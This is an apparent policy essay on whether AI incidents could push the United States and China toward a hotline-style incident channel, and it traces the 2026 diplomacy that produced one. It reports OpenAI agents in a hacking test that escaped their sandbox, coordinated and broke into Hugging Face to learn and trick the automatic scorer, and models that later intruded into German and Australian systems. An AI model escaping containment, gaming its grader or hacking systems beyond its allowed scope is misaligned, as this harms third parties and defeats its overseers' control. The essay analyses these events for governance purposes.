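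Mythos meets several of the conditions for a near-miss. Nobody doubted that it was an AI system, both countries heard about it, and many people in each saw it as a danger to themselves. But a near-miss is an event that could have gone further, and in April the company had mainly measured what its model could do and decided not to sell it. Mythos was an indicator, in the sense used in research on policy windows. Its effect in Washington supports Kingdon's view that a worsening indicator can open a policy window without a disaster.

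### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, an accident occurred while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI had relaxed some of the models' safeguards for the test and set up the test environment to keep them off the internet. The models were running as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. They escaped the test environment, pooled what they had learned and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, 700 of which joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

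METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. Early accounts had described the incident as an attempt to steal the answers.

Hugging Face noticed the breach first. It told law enforcement and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know whose system it was. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, writes that many experts he spoke to assumed a foreign government was probing American defences. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

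According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents first gained control of Hugging Face machines on 11 July. A security alert on 19 July started an investigation. On 20 July, about nine days after the agents gained control, the investigation linked them to the break-in, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public the next day. OpenAI could have made the link sooner, or prevented the break-in, if it had acted on earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and that after another alert on 27 June the staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue.

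While the attacker was unknown, people interpreted the event to fit what they already believed. Hugging Face had analysed the attack with a Chinese model because the safeguards on American models had blocked the work. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, cited this as a reason not to block American models from doing tasks that Chinese models would do. A day later it emerged that an American company had lost control of its own models, which was at least as good an argument for more restrictions.

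#### How governments reacted

A White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was monitoring the OpenAI incident. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two bills members of Congress proposed that week. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", meaning a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. The other would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing and criticised it for failing to stop the activity as it happened. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and Alabama's sent a subpoena.

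The administration did less. In early August it showed companies the final version of its framework for reviewing new models, which Axios reports contained no process for publicly reporting incidents. A company's warning in April about what a model could do seems to have influenced the White House more than an actual break-in three months later. That may be because the framework was nearly finished by July, or because the break-in did little damage.

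In China, the science ministry's newspaper covered the incident at length in fairly neutral language, while state-led social media accounts promoted the story that an American company had needed a Chinese model. In ChinaTalk's reading, Beijing expected such threats to reach China eventually but did not yet feel much urgency.

#### Whether it was a near-miss

Experts disagree about how close the event came to something worse. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the security researcher Alan Woodward says the system was told to solve a task and cheated, which he does not consider running amok. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that hacking another company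 was plainly not an acceptable way to solve it. He also thinks OpenAI was lucky that the agents hit an AI company rather than ordinary people.

Hobbhahn's point about luck is the better guide. The agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it held information about their test, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's controls would have protected a hospital if the agents had thought the information was there. OpenAI called the event a "warning shot", meaning a limited disaster or near-disaster that people expect to change minds about AI risk. Fortune (2026) had used the same phrase the day after the disclosure. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* gave less reason to expect minds to change, since it found few people ready to face what the event implied.

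The incident was a near-miss for a more damaging cyberattack, not for a war. An American company's models had broken into another American company, so Washington had no reason to suspect a foreign government for long, and a channel to Beijing would have been of little use. For relations between rivals, it is more worrying that neither the victim nor the models' owner knew who was responsible from 11 to 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have had nine days to reach its own conclusion about who was behind the attack.

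Other events did cross borders. Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and Australia disclosed that OpenAI's agents had hacked into its healthcare system. Germany and Australia are American allies, so neither was likely to see the intrusion as an American attack. These cases resemble the bomber crash at Palomares, which did damage in an allied country and gave a rival little reason to negotiate.

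### The autumn attacks and the November outages

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that cyberattacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop, the agency thought that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

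This wave of attacks did actual harm, so it was not a near-miss. Perset and Aranda's definition of a serious incident allows for it, because small incidents can add up to one, but no single attack seems to have required the urgent, large-scale response that Karson and Koh have in mind. Tracing the attacks to AI is also difficult, because victims can often see that somebody broke in but not whether an AI system helped. But criminals with AI tools threaten Chinese companies as well as American ones, so this danger is easier to treat as a shared one than most. An emergency line would do little about it, but a routine exchange of technical data on malicious software, like the one the United States and Russia agreed to in 2013, would suit the problem better.

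Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported that officials and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. According to a Fortune headline, the aviation fault was alarming enough to bring the White House situation room into action.

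At most, the outages were a false alarm. They would have been a near-miss if officials in Washington had come close to blaming a rival and retaliating, but there is no public sign that they did. The outages do illustrate the reverse of the tracing problem, since people can suspect an AI attack where none took place. AI may still have contributed indirectly. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to hurried repairs of security flaws, many of which AI had found.

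### A false warning in nuclear decision support

The most frightening possibility is that an AI system helps persuade a government that a nuclear attack has begun. Brookings imagines AI systems giving advice in past crises. In 1962 almost all of Kennedy's advisers favoured air strikes on Cuba, so an AI system trained on the doctrine of the time might have recommended them too. During the Able Archer exercise of 1983, the American general Leonard Perroots saw Soviet forces preparing real warheads and advised his superiors not to respond in kind. An AI system that followed standard procedure would probably have recommended an alert. These examples are speculative, and Brookings concedes that a good system might have advised restraint.

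AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the whole scenario is unrealistic. Researchers at King's College London found that language models reached for nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but this matters only if some government would put a model in that position. The article gives several reasons why none would:

- An opponent could manipulate the data that reaches such a system, and no records of past nuclear wars exist to train it on.
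- American law calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep the decision in human hands.
- No political leader wants to give away the most important decision of his life. In China the authority to launch belongs to one man, who is also the head of the Communist Party.
- Armies need AI for fast-moving battles with thousands of small targets. Nuclear targets are large, and planners usually choose them beforehand. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

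The argument is convincing for systems that launch missiles but less so for those that warn of them. Petrov's computer had no authority to launch anything in 1983, but it was dangerous because it falsely reported incoming missiles. Software that combines data from many sensors could make a similar mistake even if nobody had delegated a decision to it. AI Frontiers itself notes that new missiles that manoeuvre past sensors could cut the time for checking a warning from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also sees signs that the United States and China are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems.

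Such a false alarm would be a true near-miss, but it would probably not help diplomacy. The officers responsible would have the same reasons for silence as Petrov's superiors, and could also argue that the software's workings must stay secret. If the news got out, the two governments might easily agree on the danger, since each would have doubts about its own software.

### Other events that could happen

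#### Autonomous craft

Ruhl describes a scenario in which an American autonomous vessel or aircraft malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Washington would want to tell the Chinese military quickly that the craft's behaviour was unintended. Everyone would know the craft was American, but China could not tell whether a person or the software had chosen the manoeuvre, and the United States would have an obvious motive to blame the software.

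A clash like this is the closest equivalent to the naval collisions before 1972, and rules on signals and safe distances could address part of the problem. But they might not be enough with China, which objected to the American presence itself in the Hainan case. Beijing might see a malfunctioning drone near its coast as further evidence that the drone should not have been there.

#### An AI-run cyberattack that looks like a state's

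American and Chinese experts in a long-running dialogue on AI and security warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. They consider this danger urgent, according to *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes a scenario in which one country's defensive system responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what started the exchange.

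The July incident makes the first half of this scenario easy to believe. A company lost control of its agents, experts suspected a foreign government, and the company took nine days to find out. Jiang's scenario allows only minutes. A government would usually have more time than that, because few intrusions touch nuclear systems, but it might well have to act before it knew who was responsible.

A message from the rival would help only as far as the victim believed it. Suppose officials think it 60% likely that a rival state ordered an attack, and the rival then calls to say that a company's system escaped. An innocent government would say this 90% of the time, and a guilty one might say it 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of guilt falls to (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9), or about 45%, which would not reassure the officials much. Suppose the rival also hands over the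 company's records, and a guilty government could forge convincing ones only 5% of the time. The probability then falls to about 4%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a channel needs access to a company's evidence as well as a telephone.

#### Stolen model weights

If criminals or terrorists stole the weights of a model that could hack as well as Mythos, they could copy it and remove its safeguards, and neither Washington nor Beijing could recall it. Karson and Koh include such a theft among the events their channel should cover. The two governments were already discussing the danger in May 2026, when the American treasury secretary described talks on keeping powerful models away from non-governmental groups (OECD, *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks*, 2026).

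Whether a theft of model weights could count as a near-miss depends largely on who the thief is. If Chinese intelligence took them, Washington would treat the theft as espionage, and Beijing wouldn't see it as a shared problem. A theft can also go unnoticed, because the owner still has its copy. Even a company that knew of the theft would have to report it under SB 53 only if it led to death or injury. Arnold and Llerena think that companies should report thefts and losses of control even when they do no harm. This argument is stronger between states, because a state should warn its rival before the thief has used the model.

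#### Biological misuse

Police might stop someone who was using an AI system to help make a biological weapon. That would be a near-miss, and both governments would probably take it seriously because an epidemic would cross borders. But an outbreak can spread for weeks before doctors recognise it, and it might look natural, or like the work of a state laboratory. Even if investigators caught the person responsible, they would need the AI company's records to learn whether its model had made a difference. The company might have good reasons to keep those records confidential, but it might also want to limit its own liability.

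### The candidates compared

The table leaves out whether relations survive, because that depends on what else is happening between the two governments at the time.

| Event | Traceable to an AI system? | Known to both leaderships? | Seen as a shared danger? | Fault a joint measure could fix | Near-miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos alarm, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Increasingly | None, though both feared misuse | No, a warning about capability |
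| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Yes, after nine days | Yes | In part | Late notice, if the victim had been abroad | Yes, of a worse cyberattack |
| AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 | Often not | Yes | Probably, where criminals are responsible | Too little exchange of technical data | No, many actual harms |
| Outages, November 2026 | No AI attack found | Yes | No | None | No |
| False nuclear warning | Yes, by the side that had it | Probably not | Perhaps, if it came out | No duty to explain false alarms | Yes |
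| Clash of autonomous craft | The craft yes, the decision hardly | Yes | Uncertain | No agreed signals or explanations | Yes, if it stopped there |
| AI-run cyberattack mistaken for a state's | Slowly | Yes | Yes, if cleared up in time | No trusted way to show that nobody ordered it | Yes, the closest to 1962 |
| Stolen weights | Yes, if the owner notices | Uncertain | Only if the thief is not a state | No duty to warn others | Yes, if recovered before use |
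| Biological misuse | With difficulty | Eventually | Yes | Late warning | Yes, if stopped in time |

None of the 2026 events is a full equivalent of the missile crisis. The July break-in is the strongest candidate, though the comparison is weakest on shared danger. Of the possible events, a cyberattack that one government wrongly blamed on the other before learning the truth would be most likely to produce an agreement, because it would frighten both leaderships and expose a fault in how they communicate. It would also be extremely dangerous, since the misunderstanding might last too long.

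### How AI differs from 1962

Kennedy learned about the missiles in Cuba from a US spy plane, whereas the White House learned about OpenAI's agents in July 2026 from OpenAI itself. Fortune (2026) reports that executives at other AI companies were soon asking for details and that OpenAI gave no date for providing them. OpenAI published a long report five weeks later and let METR and Redwood study its records. But Mission Local reports that the two groups agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure, and that their access covered nothing after 13 July. The agents' link to Hugging Face was discovered a week after that date, so the public account of how OpenAI found out comes mainly from OpenAI.

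A government that depends on a company in this way has little to tell a rival. Even with a well-staffed channel to Beijing, US officials could not have sent a warning about what happened in July until the 20th, because they did not yet know about it. The problem is worst for unreleased models, which are often the most capable and, during tests, the least restricted. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all concerned events outside California's rules. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law.

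Harm from AI can also build up slowly or out of sight. The missile crisis lasted thirteen days, and for most of that time both leaders knew they were in a crisis. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another on 12 May, two months before they reached Hugging Face, and the hijacking of the German website became known only after about four months. Neither case was sudden, as Birkland's focusing events are. By the time officials and the public learned of these events, the companies had usually dealt with them.

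The most important difference from the Cuban missile crisis may be that the United States and China are not equally exposed. In October 1962 each superpower could destroy much of the other, and both leaders knew it. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes the July event as involving an American model, an American victim and a Chinese model that helped with the defence. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States had a problem with its companies. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by ChinaTalk, argues that China will take meaningful action only when it sees AI safety as a domestic priority.

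There are signs that China has started to take the risk of AI incidents seriously. Karson and Koh note that its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and that President Xi has spoken of losing control of technology as a particular concern. In July, a co-founder of Qihoo 360, one of China's largest cybersecurity companies, told his followers he was mainly worried that an agent never tires and can fail ten thousand times before it gets in. He did not think the lesson was that Chinese models were better. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones anyone can download, to match its own soon. If that happens, the next company to lose control of its agents could as easily be Chinese.

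## How the United States and China came to agree on an AI incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. American officials had reportedly been interested in one since at least May, two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot have started the effort, though it may have hastened it. The two governments were also extending a trade truce and planning several meetings between their leaders that year, which gave them reasons to agree on something even without the break-in.

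### Talks under President Biden

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first agreed to official talks on AI risk in November 2023, at a meeting in Woodside, California. No AI accident had prompted this. ChatGPT had been available for a year, and China had just joined the United States and other countries at a British summit on AI safety. The leaders were also repairing relations more generally, and at the same meeting they restored military contacts, which China had cut off in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

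The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on technology. The Chinese officials reportedly treated loss of control over AI as a theoretical problem. Neither government announced a second round.

Lonergan quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" as armies adopted AI. Chinese officials seem to have worried about how a rival's forces might use AI well before they worried about a system escaping its owner. Because they did not expect models to escape, a channel for reporting escapes would have made little sense to them.

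In November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither government was known to be planning to hand that decision to software, so they gave up little by agreeing. The statement set up no procedure or point of contact, which left officials with nothing to do afterwards.

The effort then lapsed. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and escalated a trade war with China, which responded by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce when they met in South Korea that October, but official AI talks did not resume for months.

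### Mythos and the Beijing summit

By early May 2026, shortly before Trump visited Beijing, American officials were reportedly considering an emergency channel with China for AI. News reports linked their interest to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed Washington in April. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, became the main American spokesman on the AI talks. Around the time of the summit, he said the two sides could have useful discussions about AI because the United States was in the lead, and that he doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead.

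This was partly a boast, but it points to a difference between the two countries. The most capable models were American, so the United States was more likely to have to warn China about an escaped model than the other way around. It was therefore proposing a channel on which it might often have to report embarrassing incidents of its own.

The summit on 13–15 May did not produce a channel. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing. Ten days after the summit, Fudan University (2026) gave a more positive view, arguing that the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments.

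At the summit's state dinner on 14 May, Trump also invited Xi to the White House on 24 September, which gave officials four months to prepare something for the leaders to announce. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, the Beijing meeting would probably be the first of four between the two leaders in 2026.

There is little public record of what they did with the first three. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about reports that Trump expected to discuss AI with Xi. The spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). He was presumably referring to what the leaders had said in May, not presenting AI as a new subject raised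 by the break-in. Chinese spokesmen often use this phrase, though, and it is little indication of whether negotiations were under way.

By early September, journalists were asking about a specific plan for an AI dialogue. Li (2026) reported in *中美将举行人工智能对话？* on 7 September that the Chinese government would say only that the two sides were in contact on AI.

### The September agreement

On the weekend of 19–20 September, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that Sunday that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026), he compared AI to other cross-border activities and said more transparency between the two leading AI powers was very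 important. He did not mention the July break-in as a reason.

The Chinese account was much vaguer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a state news agency report, placed the exchange within consultations on trade and the economy. China's commerce ministry later called it the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, as did Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. But officials from both countries had discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier. Roytburg also points out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while his officials discussed them.

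Trump and Xi held their talks on Thursday 24 September. The next day, three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing one. The agreement established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and provided for "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

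The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed both the channel and the November dialogue. Lonergan quotes China's summary of the leaders' talks, which adds that they could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI "must be kept under human control".

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The difference may be only branding, but it could also affect what the channel covers. An American official might take "SI incidents" to mean those involving the most advanced models, while a Chinese official might take "AI incidents" to include a malfunction in an ordinary naval drone.

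Both governments quickly said what they had not agreed to. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the US president's technology adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Beijing, a foreign journalist suggested that the new mechanism followed American thinking more than Chinese. China had long favoured agreements among many countries that covered ethics as well as safety, whereas this one involved only two countries and concentrated on warnings. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not dispute this. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that he said the United Nations should remain the main forum but that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly.

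The United States proposed the channel, and China accepted something close to the American design. That could become a problem, because China has previously suspended channels that the United States visibly wanted more than China did.

### What the governments left undecided

The fact sheet does not define what counts as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) writes that some people had likened the channel to a Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through it or what a notice would contain.

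Bessent has described the threshold in two ways. In September he spoke of incidents that could affect national security, and in November he said each government would quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American hospital's billing system, Beijing would have to decide under the first description whether the break-in could affect American national security. Under the second, it would only have to decide whether the break-in was serious, but it would have nothing to report until the company realised that the agents were its own.

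It is also unclear who would answer. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* finds nothing in the public statements about staff, or about what either side should do after an alert. Nor is it clear which Chinese ministry is in charge. On 8 October, a journalist asked the foreign ministry when the first session would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the "competent department". Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* does not record her naming it. Vice Premier He had led the September talks, so the economic ministries may be responsible, but they are not an obvious choice to take an urgent call about a cyberattack.

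The lack of a plan for what to do after an alert could be the most dangerous of these gaps. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and an understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack. A warning alone does not remove this danger. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had escaped and might be inside Chinese networks, Chinese officials might ask for the developer's records, disconnect important systems or suspect that the warning was a cover story. Washington would then have to interpret their response.

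The fullest public description of what China might want comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television. Wallstreetcn reprinted its early October article as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time before the summit was very short, so the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The article recommends that they first agree on categories and grades of risk, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The article also recommends giving other countries a voice.

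These proposals are more demanding than anything the United States has announced. A penalty for silence would go well beyond the 1963 hotline agreement, which did not define an emergency. But Yuyuan Tantian, not the foreign ministry, published the proposals, and the article does not make clear how many of them came from Chinese negotiators.

### The November session and the Shenzhen meeting

It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 10 November the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the two countries had held technical-level talks and heard each other's views but had nothing to announce. He called the matter "a work in progress", according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). On the same day Bessent told an audience in New York that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed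 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two statements are compatible if the governments had agreed on the channel in principle but had not yet worked out how to run it.

A week later EconoTimes noted that neither government had announced a date for the session. Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month, although the leaders had already met in Shenzhen. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments might count the conversation there as the promised exchange, although it does not seem to have covered the specific questions officials had postponed.

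Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. The Chinese summary said more generally that the two countries should ensure AI always stayed under human control.

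This understanding goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, news reports of it rely on Bessent's description, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how it would work. A "major" action could mean a missile strike or only the start of a war, and a human could be "involved" by choosing each target or by approving a list of a thousand. The understanding also does not settle what the incident channel is for.

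### Explaining the agreement

Any explanation has to account for the American request, the Chinese acceptance and the date. These may well have had different causes.

#### Why Washington asked

Mythos is the most likely reason the Trump administration changed its position. Researchers had proposed AI channels with China for years, but the administration showed little public interest in one during its first fifteen months. Within weeks of the Mythos alarm, it was considering one. The evidence about Moscow in 1963 is similar, because there too the government's position changed shortly after an event that gave it a reason to change.

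The administration was also preparing for the Beijing summit in those weeks. Officials preparing for a summit look for things to propose, so they might have taken up the idea of a channel even without Mythos. But they could have chosen many other subjects, and the administration issued an executive order on reviewing new models in June, which suggests that its concern about AI was real.

A second objection is that Mythos seems to have warranted a different measure. People in Washington mostly feared that criminals or foreign governments would use such a model to hack, and a channel for reporting accidents does little to prevent that. Officials may not have distinguished carefully between misuse and accidents. In May Bessent also described talks on keeping powerful models away from non-governmental groups, so the channel appears to have started as one part of a broader attempt to discuss AI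 risk. An incident channel suited the July break-in much better than it suited the alarm over Mythos that had prompted the channel.

#### Why China accepted

One explanation is that Chinese officials had come to see loss of control as a real problem. In Geneva in 2024 they reportedly treated it as theoretical. By 2025 China's national emergency plan included AI security incidents, and in October 2026 Yuyuan Tantian wrote that both countries needed to know immediately if a model escaped. The emergency plan predated Mythos and the July break-in, so Chinese thinking had begun to change without either. A government that plans for AI emergencies at home can also make better use of a foreign warning, because it has some idea which officials should receive it.

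But the emergency plan already existed in May 2026, when Trump and Xi discussed AI and signed nothing. The plan may explain why China was open to a channel, but it doesn't explain why China agreed in September rather than May.

Trade gives a more direct reason. In May CSIS thought that Xi wanted to extend the truce, gain time and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. The same officials then negotiated AI and trade together. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the September summit extended the truce by two months and produced a Chinese commitment to buy American coal and plans for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. A new Board of Trade, which the leaders had discussed in May, started work that week. The AI channel likewise went from a conversation in Beijing to an announcement in Washington. China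 wanted the summit to go well, and by accepting a channel with no defined duties it could please its host while committing to little.

China also accepted the channel without winning what it most wanted on AI. It had complained in Geneva about American technology restrictions, and Stan reports that in September 2026 the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped. The leaders still met in Shenzhen three days after the US Commerce Department tightened the rules further. Beijing may never have made easier access to chips a condition of AI talks, and it evidently did not insist on it in 2026.

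The truce agreed in October 2025 does not explain the AI channel by itself, since the channel came eleven months later. The truce probably made China willing to accept a reasonable American request, but Washington made no such request until it became worried about AI. If China agreed mainly for the sake of the truce, it will probably let the channel lapse when relations worsen, but if it agreed because it fears losing control of AI, it has a reason to keep the channel during a dispute and to press for clear rules. AsiaOne reports that the future of the truce will probably depend on a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

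#### Why it happened in September

The simplest explanation for the timing is that the leaders had already arranged to meet then. OpenAI disclosed the July break-in on 21 July, and the White House announced the channel 66 days later. The short interval is weak evidence of a connection, because Trump had chosen the summit date on 14 May, before the break-in happened. Any agreement prepared for that summit would have come 66 days after the disclosure, whether or not the two were related.

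The break-in may still have helped the proposal survive. The May summit had produced no AI agreement, and officials could easily have dropped the subject over the summer. The July break-in gave them an incident to discuss. Yuyuan Tantian's emphasis on escaped models also fits the break-in better than Mythos. However, Bessent did not cite the break-in when he proposed the channel. The White House's August framework for reviewing models also left out public incident reporting, so the break-in had not made such reporting a general priority.

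By September many people were openly worried about AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said on 14 September that fear of catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the summit's agenda. Australia's disclosure that OpenAI's agents had entered its healthcare system added to the concern that month. Trump was resisting calls to slow AI development because he thought a slowdown would help China catch up, and Lonergan quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". An incident channel let him respond to public concern without slowing any American company.

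Public alarm may have helped get the proposal finished, but it cannot have created it. Journalists were asking about a planned dialogue by 7 September. A Chinese negotiator's complaint about a lack of time would be odd if the two governments had worked on the channel steadily since May, four months earlier. The United States also announced its proposal only four days before the leaders met. Both facts suggest that serious negotiation began late, perhaps in late August or September, when the July break-in and the growing alarm could have influenced it. Ordinary bureaucratic delay before a deadline could also explain the shortage of time.

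The evidence best supports Mythos as the source of the American request and the truce and summits as the reason China agreed. The July break-in probably helped, but it seems likely that the two countries would have reached some agreement in September without it. The governments' internal records could change this assessment, particularly if they showed that the proposal had been abandoned in June.

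### The channel and the 1963 hotline

| | 1963 hotline | 2026 AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed beforehand | By both governments, in draft disarmament treaties | By researchers, with no known government proposal before the Mythos alarm |
| Event that changed minds | A crisis that frightened both leaderships | An alarm about capability, mainly in Washington, and later a break-in between American companies |
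| Time from event to agreement | Eight months | About five months from Mythos, two from disclosure of the July break-in |
| Fault to fix | Private messages between leaders took hours | No agreed route for warning a rival about an escaped or stolen model |
| Text | A memorandum covering circuits, languages, equipment and costs | One line in a fact sheet, and a similar commitment from China |

The table compares different stages of agreement, which makes the AI channel look faster than the hotline. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a text specifying what their engineers were to build. The September announcement of the AI channel is closer to the Soviet Union's acceptance in principle of the American proposal on 5 April 1963. That acceptance came a little over five months after the missile crisis ended, and the AI announcement came about as long after Mythos.

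The preparation also differed. By 1962 both superpowers had already included better communications in their disarmament proposals. Many people outside government had proposed an AI channel, but there was no official draft that officials could take out of a larger treaty. This may be one reason the result was so thin. But the Soviet Union in 1963 and China in 2026 both accepted a limited link while a larger dispute remained unsettled, over disarmament for Moscow and over chips for Beijing.

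The biggest difference is that the 1963 hotline addressed a problem both sides had experienced. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both dealt with slow messages, and their staffs could say exactly how many hours a letter had taken. The United States and China had not yet needed to warn each other about an escaped model, so they had no examples of late warnings or misdirected calls. Engineers in 1963 could test whether the new line was faster than the old one, but in 2026 the governments first have to decide what the channel should carry. Without an incident they both remember, each may have a different kind in mind.

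The hotline's later pace gives a rough idea of whether the AI channel is behind. The superpowers signed a text 76 days after acceptance in principle and had a working line 147 days after acceptance. Counting from the White House announcement on 25 September, the equivalent dates for the AI channel would be 10 December 2026 and 19 February 2027.

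## Whether governments should wait for an AI crisis

Few people argue that governments should wait for an AI crisis before they agree on confidence-building measures, but more predict that governments will wait whatever anyone advises. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make that prediction in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House. They think that competition between the United States and China makes binding rules close to impossible for now, and that lasting rules may emerge only when "the political costs of inaction clearly exceed the costs of coordination". Much of their paper is about how governments should prepare in the meantime. But some of the reasons for expecting delay also suggest that an early agreement would be worth little.

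### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows which fault to fix. Officials knew how many hours a letter had taken to reach the president during the Cuban missile crisis, and Swedish officials knew how long they had gone without a warning after Chernobyl. American and Chinese negotiators have no such shared experience with AI. They could spend a year on rules for escaped models, only for the first serious incident to involve stolen model weights or a naval drone.

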